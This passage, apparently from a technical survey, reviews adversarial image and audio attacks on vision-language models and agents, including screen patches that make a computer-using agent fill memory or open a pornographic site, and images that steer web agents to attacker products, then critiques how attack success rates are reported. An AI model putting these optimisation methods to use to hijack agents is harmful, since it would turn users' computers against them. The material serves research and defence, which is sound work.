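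A new model has a different connector W and often a different encoder, so it turns the same picture into different visual tokens. Its language model may also respond differently to them. The result for the model with the separately trained connector fits this account. That model began with the same encoder and language model as the attacked one, but its connector had already changed by the time its language model started to train. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way visual features enter the language model is critical for transfer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the language models also ended up with different weights.

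Later work has tried constraining how the attack image is optimised. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) seeks a single image that works for any harmful request and on unseen models. It applies random transformations to the image during optimisation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and uses a loss based on the meaning of the answer instead of its exact tokens.

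### A planted patch on a computer screen

A computer-using agent is a program that uses a VLM to operate a computer for its user. It takes a screenshot, chooses an action, carries it out with the mouse, keyboard or a command, and repeats. If an adversarial image changes the model's output, the computer may carry out the attacker's commands before anyone reads them.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested this with agents in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment from Microsoft. Before the model sees a screenshot, a screen parser finds the buttons, icons and pieces of text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. The model then receives the annotated screenshot together with a long text made up of:

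- the system prompt, which sets out the agent's role, the commands it may use, the output format and several worked examples
- the user's request
- a record of earlier actions and the agent's own notes
- the parser's list of screen elements

The whole text was about 4,000 tokens long for the Windows desktop, where the parser found 18 elements, and about 5,200 for a social media page with 62 elements.

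The attacker controls one patch of the screen, either the middle of the desktop wallpaper or the picture in the first post of a feed on the social network Bluesky. Aichberger and colleagues say each patch covers about a seventh of the screenshot, but based on the pixel dimensions they give, the one in the post covers closer to a ninth. The perturbation limit was 25/255. On the wallpaper, they faded the perturbation towards the edges of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

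They chose two target outputs. The 33-token target makes the computer fill up its memory, and the 52-token target opens a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the target exactly. The main model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta (2024), used with the parser OmniParser. They measured success at temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with five sampled outputs for each combination of patch, request and screen.

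The optimisation stopped only when every target token had a probability above 0.99. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole target gives a success rate at temperature 1 of at least 72% for the shorter target and 59% for the longer one, as long as the request and the screen stay the same.

### One request and one screen

Aichberger and colleagues first optimised each patch for one request and one screenshot. All four patches succeeded every time under those conditions, at temperatures 0 and 1. The table shows the results of changing either the request or the screen.

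| Patch and target | New requests, τ = 0 | New requests, τ = 1 | New screens, τ = 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, 33 tokens | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Wallpaper, 52 tokens | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Post, 33 tokens | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Post, 52 tokens | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The requests were everyday computer tasks, such as starting a timer or exporting a document as a PDF. Aichberger and colleagues describe a test set of 12 unseen requests, but the success rates under greedy decoding and their standard deviations match 21, 18, 13 and 23 successes out of 23. They had 24 requests in total and used one in the optimisation, so they probably tested on the other 23.

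Even the lowest rate, 0.31, is higher than the 0.22 that Single-P reached on OpenFlamingo with the one-word target "unknown". The comparison is rough because the models, budgets and stopping rules differ.

*Hidden Tail* left open whether sampling weakens attacks more on new prompts than on the original one. Here it clearly does, since raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate by 0.25 to 0.54 under new requests but did not lower it under the original request. The patch in the last row seems to transfer perfectly under greedy decoding, but more than half of its sampled outputs fail.

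A small loss of confidence per token is enough to cause this. A success rate of 0.46 over 52 tokens corresponds to an average probability of about 0.985 for each, compared with at least 0.99 under the original request. (This is a rough figure, since the rate is an average over requests with different probabilities.)

### Many requests and many screens

The next four patches were each optimized for 12 requests and 12 screenshots (144 combinations), with eight random combinations in each step. This took 20,000 steps for the wallpaper and 28,000 for the post, compared with 600 and 3,000 for a single combination. Aichberger and colleagues tested the patches on 12 other requests and 12 other screenshots. Under greedy decoding, all the rates were 0.99 or 1.00. The table shows the rates at temperature 1.

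| Test conditions, τ = 1 | Wallpaper, 33 tokens | Wallpaper, 52 tokens | Post, 33 tokens | Post, 52 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen requests, seen screens | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| New requests, seen screens | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Seen requests, new screens | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| New requests, new screens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

A new request has almost no effect on how well these patches work, but a new screen has more, especially on the social media page, where the posts below the patch change and the parser's list changes with them. The wallpaper patch was always in the centre with no icons over it, and the post containing the patch was always first in the feed, so the results don't show what happens when the patch appears somewhere else.

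Sampling did not disrupt the longer target more than the shorter one, although the longer target has 19 more tokens where an error could occur. The optimisation required the same high probability for every token, so other differences between the patches evidently mattered more than length.

Intermediate temperatures weakened the attack only slightly. The next table gives its success rates for new requests on new screens. The lower half shows results with OmniParser replaced by a parser built from GroundingDINO and TesseractOCR, which the attacker did not use in the optimisation.

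| Patch and parser | τ = 0 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, 33 tokens, same parser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Wallpaper, 52 tokens, same parser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Post, 33 tokens, same parser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Post, 52 tokens, same parser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Wallpaper, 33 tokens, new parser | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Wallpaper, 52 tokens, new parser | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
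| Post, 33 tokens, new parser | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Post, 52 tokens, new parser | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Most of the loss comes between 0.5 and 1, because at 0.5 a token that is already likely becomes almost certain.

High temperatures also make the agent less reliable. In a separate test, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to open Bluesky and summarise the latest posts. It found the site within ten steps in every run at the lower temperatures, but failed to do so in four out of five runs at temperature 1. An operator who wants a reliable agent will therefore choose a low temperature, but the attack also works best at low temperatures.

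### How the long context helps and hinders

A request of a sentence or two makes up only about 1% of a 4,000-token text. Two agents with different requests therefore receive nearly the same input, and their gradients probably agree more than they would for two questions without the surrounding text. This may be why a patch optimised for a single request worked so well on others.

The system prompt also helps the attacker by fixing the form of the answer. Whatever the user asks for, the agent is supposed to produce a block of code with commands from a known list. A command is therefore a normal output for the agent, whereas CroPA's target "unknown" is an odd reply to a request for a caption. The first command of the 52-token target appears word for word in the system prompt's examples, which may make those tokens more likely even before the attacker changes the image.

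The same long text can also make the attack less reliable. The model processes thousands of text tokens besides the image, and a patch fitted to one long text may depend on details that change, such as the parser's list. Replacing the parser changed the numbered boxes and the list but not the underlying screens. With the seen requests and seen screens, this lowered the greedy success rate from 1.00 to 0.78 and 0.69 for the two wallpaper patches and to 0.81 for the shorter post target, while the longer post target stayed at 1.00. The study did not test the same attack with a short context, so the net effect of length remains unknown.

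Audio attacks are also sensitive to context. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings to make a model that processes them misbehave, for example by misusing a tool, whatever the user had asked. They attribute the sensitivity to competition between the altered audio and the rest of the input for the model's attention. Their method optimises the audio over many contexts and directs the model's attention towards it. Across 13 models, average success on unseen user contexts ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The attacker needs the weights of the model or a closely related one, but neither sees nor controls what the user says or types. Chen and colleagues also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to carry out unauthorised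 actions.

### What the attacker must know

The agent's earlier actions are another part of the text that the attacker cannot see. To test their effect, Aichberger and colleagues let the agent navigate to Bluesky by itself, so that the input included its record of previous steps. They then inserted the patches for many requests and screens into the screenshot.

| Target | Screens | τ = 0 | τ = 1 |
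|---|---|---|---|
| 33 tokens | seen | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 33 tokens | new | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 52 tokens | seen | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 52 tokens | new | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Under greedy decoding, these patches had worked every time on new screens when the agent encountered them at its first step, so the added history matters a good deal. The temperature 1 figures are less certain because only one of the five runs at that temperature reached the site.

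The attacker thus doesn't need to know the exact request, screen or history, and can succeed without knowing the parser, though less often. Aichberger and colleagues used the default system prompt from Windows Agent Arena both to optimise the patches and to test them, so their results don't show whether the patches would work on an agent whose operator has rewritten that prompt. The attacker does have to know the format of the agent's commands, because the computer won't carry out commands in the wrong format.

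Success depends most on whether the patch was optimised on the target model. A further patch, optimised jointly on three Llama 3.2 models for 74,000 steps, made each of them produce the 33-token target in at least 93% of trials with new requests and screens at temperature 1. It never succeeded at any temperature on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though that model is the version of one of the three before instruction training. Aichberger and colleagues did see the probability of the target rise slightly on the fourth model. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer, which may be absent here because exact commands are a harder goal than a harmful answer.

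### When the right output changes from page to page

A fixed target text suits a program that does the same thing on every computer, but it works less well on web pages. A shopping agent might answer "click element 21", but that element can be the attacker's product on one page and a competitor's on the next.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes Chameleon, an attack that optimises one image to keep working when the rest of the page changes. In a case study with UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a single altered picture among the recommendations on a home page made the agent open a promotional site instead of the first playlist. According to *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), Chameleon still targets the same output text on every page.

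Han and colleagues' own attack, WebMirage, rearranges copies of a page during the optimisation and each time sets the target to the number assigned to the attacker's item. The attacker needs the model's weights, the agent's code and a rough idea of the site's layout and its visitors' usual goals, but not the user's exact request or the exact page. At test time, the attacker controls one picture, such as a product photograph.

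Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test site, with four agent designs and six VLMs. They counted a trial as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of trials on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. They also report that the images work on VLMs they did not use in the optimisation, unlike the patches of Aichberger and colleagues. The attack's goal may explain part of the difference, since an agent already looking for a product to click only has to be steered from one suitable item to another.

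## What a published attack success rate does and does not show

WebMirage's success rate of 91.9% is an average over many tasks, websites and models. Most published rates are also averages, usually over images and prompts. Attacks that behave very differently can have the same average.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher tests each of 100 adversarial images with the same ten prompts, and 600 of the 1,000 image-prompt pairs succeed. The mean attack success rate is 60%, but several patterns could produce it.

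| Pattern | Images that work on all ten prompts | Images that work on at least one | Success rate of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 images work on every prompt, 40 on none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Every image works on six prompts, but not the same six | 0% | 100% | about 60% |
| Every image works on the same six prompts | 0% | 100% | 100% for six, 0% for four |

Which column matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who perturbs photographs so that a model can't read out an address needs each image to work on every question, so only the pattern in the top row protects any photographs. A jailbreaker who can reword a request until the model complies needs only one prompt that works, so the any-prompt rate matters. That rate rises with the number of prompts tested, much as any-of-k success rises with the number of answers.

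When many people each ask one question about a planted image, the mean success rate is the right measure if it weights prompts by how often people use them, but benchmarks usually weight groups of prompts equally. For example, CroPA's overall rate of 0.74 on OpenFlamingo in 2024 gives a quarter of the weight to captioning prompts, the group on which the attack succeeds least often. The rate would be 0.50 if 70% of users asked for a caption and 10% used each of the other three groups, and 0.85 if the 70% asked general questions instead.

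Which attack looks better can also depend on how results are combined. In a text-only test on six models, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured an average success rate of 13.6% for plain harmful requests and 19.3% for AIM, a template that gives the model a persona. When a request counted as a success if any of its repeated queries succeeded, the rate was 30.0% for plain requests and 23.3% for AIM. If plain requests and AIM were tested with the same number of queries, AIM helps an attacker who has one attempt but is worse than a plain request for one who has many.

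Averaging success rates over several attacks hides differences between models. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran the same set of multimodal attacks on 15 models. The MML attack was the most widely effective, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 resisted it strongly. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to the CSDJ attack, which worked less well on the open models. A reader who saw only the average for Opus 4.8 would infer that it was moderately vulnerable to every attack.

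### Why 1,000 pairs are not 1,000 trials

The ten results for one image are not independent, because an adversarial image that barely changes the visual tokens will probably fail with every prompt. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p, √(p(1 − p)/N), assumes N independent trials. With p = 0.6 and N = 1,000, it gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%.

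If 60 images work on every prompt and 40 on none, the other nine prompts add no information about an image once one result is known. The effective N is 100, and the interval widens to about 50% to 70%. Most real data lie between these extremes. With m prompts per image and a correlation of ρ between results for the same image, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 270 independent trials.

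Prompts can also be the main source of uncertainty. If every image works on the same six of the ten prompts, testing another thousand images would not show how well the attack works on new prompts. N is then the number of prompts, and the same formula with N = 10 gives a rough interval of 30% to 90%.

Repeating an attack with the same prompt and configuration measures how much random sampling changes the result. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes repeating each attempt ten times for this reason. It reports that 60.69% ± 0.34 of LLaVA's answers to images optimised on InstructBLIP were toxic. If the 0.34 is the spread over repetitions, sampling noise is small for these inputs. New images or prompts could still change the rate by much more.

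### How papers score attacks on commercial models

Most attacks on commercial models optimise an image on public encoders such as CLIP and send it to the victim model with a request for a description. Another language model then compares the description with the attacker's target text.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches random crops of the image to the target. Its title reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Two later attacks build on this approach. SAGA, from *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026), concentrates the changes on regions that an open model attends to. TGGR, from *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues), combines a target picture with the target text and removes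 the part of the picture's gradient that conflicts with the text's gradient.

In the earlier *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce perturbations for any target picture. They used a different test, giving the victim model the perturbed image and the target text and asking how well the two matched.

| Attack | Commercial models | Question | Successful if |
|---|---|---|---|
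| SAGA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast | "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words" (in the published examples) | gpt-oss-20b rates similarity to the target above 0.5 |
| TGGR | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 | "Describe this image in one concise sentence, no longer than 20 words" | GPT-4o rates similarity above 0.3 |
| AnyAttack | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | "Evaluate the relationship between the given image and text" | the model chooses "highly relevant" or "partially relevant" |

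None of the three papers reports the temperature or the number of answers per image in its main text, so a reader can't tell whether a success was the model's usual answer or a rare one. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) also uses a general request, "What is the content of the image?", in its examples on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

The number of images behind a success rate can also be unclear. Huang and colleagues selected 200 images, but every success rate they report is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each rate comes from 50 images. If so, TGGR's 96% on GPT-4o is 48 out of 50 (95% interval about 87% to 99%), and M-Attack's 82% in the same table is 41 out of 50 (69% to 90%). GPT-4o was both the victim and the judge in this comparison, and the paper reports no check with a second judge.

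AnyAttack's multiple-choice question makes success easier because it shows the model the target text, which an ordinary user would not supply, and counts partial relevance as success. On 100 target images, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The paper gives no rate for clean images, but two weak attacks in the same table scored between 0% and 2%, so the models evidently did not call every image-text pair partially relevant. The result is good evidence that the perturbation carries some of the target's content, but it doesn't show how often the model would mention that content without being shown the target text.

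Some papers use a stronger attack on commercial models than on open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found its default attack less effective on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, so its reported results for these models use several surrogate models and random changes to the input during optimisation. Comparing these rates with the default attack's rates on open models would make the commercial models look weaker than they are.

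### How similar is similar enough?

Kwak and colleagues tested their attack and several others on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For four models, they also report how the success rate changes with the similarity threshold. The results for M-Attack follow.

| Similarity above | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
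| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The same attack succeeds half the time or a ninth of the time, depending on the threshold. The figures for GPT-5 mini contain an error. Its rate rises from 0.24 to 0.35 when the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, which is impossible because every answer that scores above 0.5 also scores above 0.3. Without that model, the averages still fall steeply, from 0.59 to 0.40, 0.28 and 0.14.

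Under the judge's instructions, two texts score 0.3 to 0.5 if they share a general theme but describe different things, and 0.5 to 0.7 if they describe the same subject with missing details or from another perspective. Scores from 0.7 to 0.8 require the core meaning to agree. If the target is two giraffes beside a building in a zoo, a description of elephants in a zoo might pass a threshold of 0.3. That would show that the attack displaced the original content, but not that the attacker can choose a particular false statement.

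Keyword counts have similar problems. Kwak and colleagues also measured how many of the target's keywords appeared in the caption, at three levels of strictness. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, M-Attack scored 0.68, 0.45 and 0.12, from loosest to strictest. X-Transfer, an attack that almost never succeeded according to the language-model judge, still scored between 0.18 and 0.24 on the loosest measure across the four models. Much of that is probably chance overlap between ordinary captions, so a loose keyword score of 0.2 may mean the attack did nothing.

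Studies that use the same threshold can still differ in their judges, images and victim models. At a threshold of 0.3, AnyAttack scored 42% on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but 10% to 14% on the four newer models tested by Kwak and colleagues. These results don't show how much of the gap is due to the newer models being more robust. Differences in matching rules may also explain part of the disagreement over contextual injection on BLIP-2.

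A published success rate also depends on whether the attack must produce the target content or only fool the model. *SGHA-Attack* reports that M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 in 52% of cases but produced the intended content in only 7%. The rates for its own attack were 67% and 26%. An abstract that quoted only the fooling rates would make both attacks seem much more controllable than they were.

### A proposal for a common measure

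Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack*, proposed a common scoring method to make such results comparable. A language model is given a description of the clean image, the target text and the victim model's answer. It scores the answer 0 if it still fits the clean image, 0.5 if it fits neither text and 1 if it fits the target. The proposed attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores. In one example, the clean image showed a rooster, the target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the victim model described a small bus, which scored 0.5.

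Giving half a point for a wrong answer makes the average hard to interpret. Let h be the share of answers that fit the target and w the share that fit neither text. The paper reports a targeted rate and a fooling rate:

targeted rate = h + w/2 and fooling rate = h + w

Subtracting the fooling rate from twice the targeted rate therefore gives h.

| Model | Targeted rate | Fooling rate | Answers that fit the target (h) |
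|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

If the reported rates follow the printed formula, almost none of the attacks on LLaVA produced the target, and nearly all of the 14.5% is half credit for other wrong answers. The other attacks in the table fit this reading, because their fooling rates on LLaVA are also a little under twice their targeted rates. Reporting the share of each of the three scores separately would keep the proposal's useful distinction between losing the original content and gaining the target.

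Xie and colleagues also measure the CLIP similarity between the answer and the target text, for both clean and attacked images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score was 44.6 on clean images and 48.7 on attacked ones, while for UniDiffuser it rose from 40.2 to 75.2. Since an unrelated description already scores above 40, the attacked score alone would be misleading. They report no attack success rate for clean images, although the judge could score those answers in the same way.

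*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) averages the success rate of untargeted caption attacks over many similarity thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.005. Its attack raised this average from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o. Averaging prevents a team from picking the most flattering threshold, but correct captions may also fall below the higher ones. Even the pictures that Zhao and colleagues generated from their target sentences had a similarity of only 0.31 to those sentences. A paper that reports an averaged rate therefore also needs to report the rate for clean images.

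### What a test with one prompt can establish

Testing an attack with a single prompt can prove that a weakness exists. If a small perturbation makes GPT-5 mini describe giraffes where there are none, its developer has a problem to fix, even if the attack fails with other prompts. Using one standard prompt also makes attacks easier to compare, because differences in wording can't favour one of them.

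A test with one prompt can also match real use when the attack is a jailbreak or when the software always asks the same question. For example, a moderation service may ask for a description of each upload. Zhang and colleagues mention attacks that make such a service mistake a harmless landscape for a violent image and remove it. The attacker may not know the service's exact instruction, but a general request for a description is a reasonable guess.

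None of this provides an estimate of how often a planted image would fool strangers. For an image x, that rate is

R(x) = Σ w(p) · q(x, p), over all prompts p

where w(p) is the share of users who ask p, and q(x, p) is the probability that one answer meets the criterion under the service's decoding settings. A test with a single prompt and one answer per image gives a rough estimate of the average q for that prompt. It contains no information about w or about q for any other prompt.

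A caption test probably overestimates the success of attacks on image features. VEAttack harmed captions about twice as much as answers to general questions, and the attacks on commercial models described above also work through the features of public encoders. The difference may be smaller for targeted attacks, where a lucky guess at the right answer matters less. A caption test would underestimate the success of an attack such as CroPA, since captioning was its hardest task on OpenFlamingo.

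### When reported rates overstate or understate the risk

The perturbation is meant to leave the photograph looking the same, so a user who can see it may notice a wrong answer, such as a description of two giraffes when the photograph shows a street. The danger is greater for blind users and for software that acts without a person checking the image, but a mean ASR does not reflect this difference.

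Websites may also compress or resize an image before a model receives it. In Kwak and colleagues' tests on four models, JPEG compression lowered SAGA's average success rate from 0.49 to 0.45, and blurring lowered it to 0.41. DPS, a defence that also uses the model's answers to parts of the image, lowered it to 0.24. An attacker can prepare for such changes by optimising over randomly transformed copies, which raised the rates to 0.53 with JPEG compression, 0.51 with blurring and 0.37 with DPS. A rate measured without such changes can therefore be about right for an attacker who prepares for them but too high for one who doesn't.

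Other choices, such as exact match and a single greedy answer, can make the risk look smaller than it is. Published rates also usually describe randomly paired images and targets, whereas an attacker can choose the pair and test it before publishing. M-Attack's average success rate at the strictest threshold was 11%. If each pair had that chance of success and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who prepared ten pairs would have a 69% chance of finding at least one that works. A low rate for one attack also does not prove that a model is robust. M-Attack succeeded on 36% of images against Gemini 2.5 Flash at the 0.5 threshold, and SAGA later reached 52% with the same surrogate models and budget.

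### What to report

These problems suggest a protocol for tests of adversarial images:

1. **Held-out prompts by task.** Keep the prompts for the final test separate from those used to optimise the image or choose its settings. Report captioning, classification, general questions and image-specific questions separately, then state how the overall figure weights them.
2. **Exact wording.** Publish every test prompt, including any limit on the length of the answer and any text that reveals the target.
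3. **System prompt and context.** Give the system prompt, chat template and earlier turns. For a commercial service that hides them, give the model version and the date, and say whether the test used the programming interface or the public chat page.
4. **Decoding settings.** State the decoding rule, temperature, top-p and top-k limits, and maximum answer length. Include greedy decoding and the service's default settings if both are available.
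5. **Number of answers.** Sample k answers for each image and prompt, and report both the average success rate of single answers and the any-of-k rate.
6. **Results for each image.** Publish a table with one row per image and one column per prompt, so that readers can calculate the mean, all-prompts and any-prompt rates themselves. Include the answers, the judge's instructions and the scores, so that others can apply a different threshold.
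7. **Clean-image baseline.** Run the unperturbed images with the same prompts, settings, k and judge. In an untargeted test, another option is to count only the cases that were correct before the attack, as *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) does for matching images with captions.
8. **Intervals grouped by image.** Draw images at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each image together, and recalculate the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. To generalise to new questions as well, resample the prompts in the same way.

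When comparing two attacks, a researcher should test both on the same sample of images and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their success rates. Separate intervals for the two rates can overlap even if one attack succeeds and the other fails on nearly every image where their results differ.

With 100 images, 40 prompts and ten answers per pair, the protocol requires 80,000 answers across the attacked and clean versions. If that is too many, reducing the number of answers per pair usually loses less precision than reducing the number of images, because answers to the same image and prompt tend to be similar. However, using more images also takes more optimisation time for attacks such as CroPA. At seven minutes per image, 100 images take about 12 hours and 500 take about 58.
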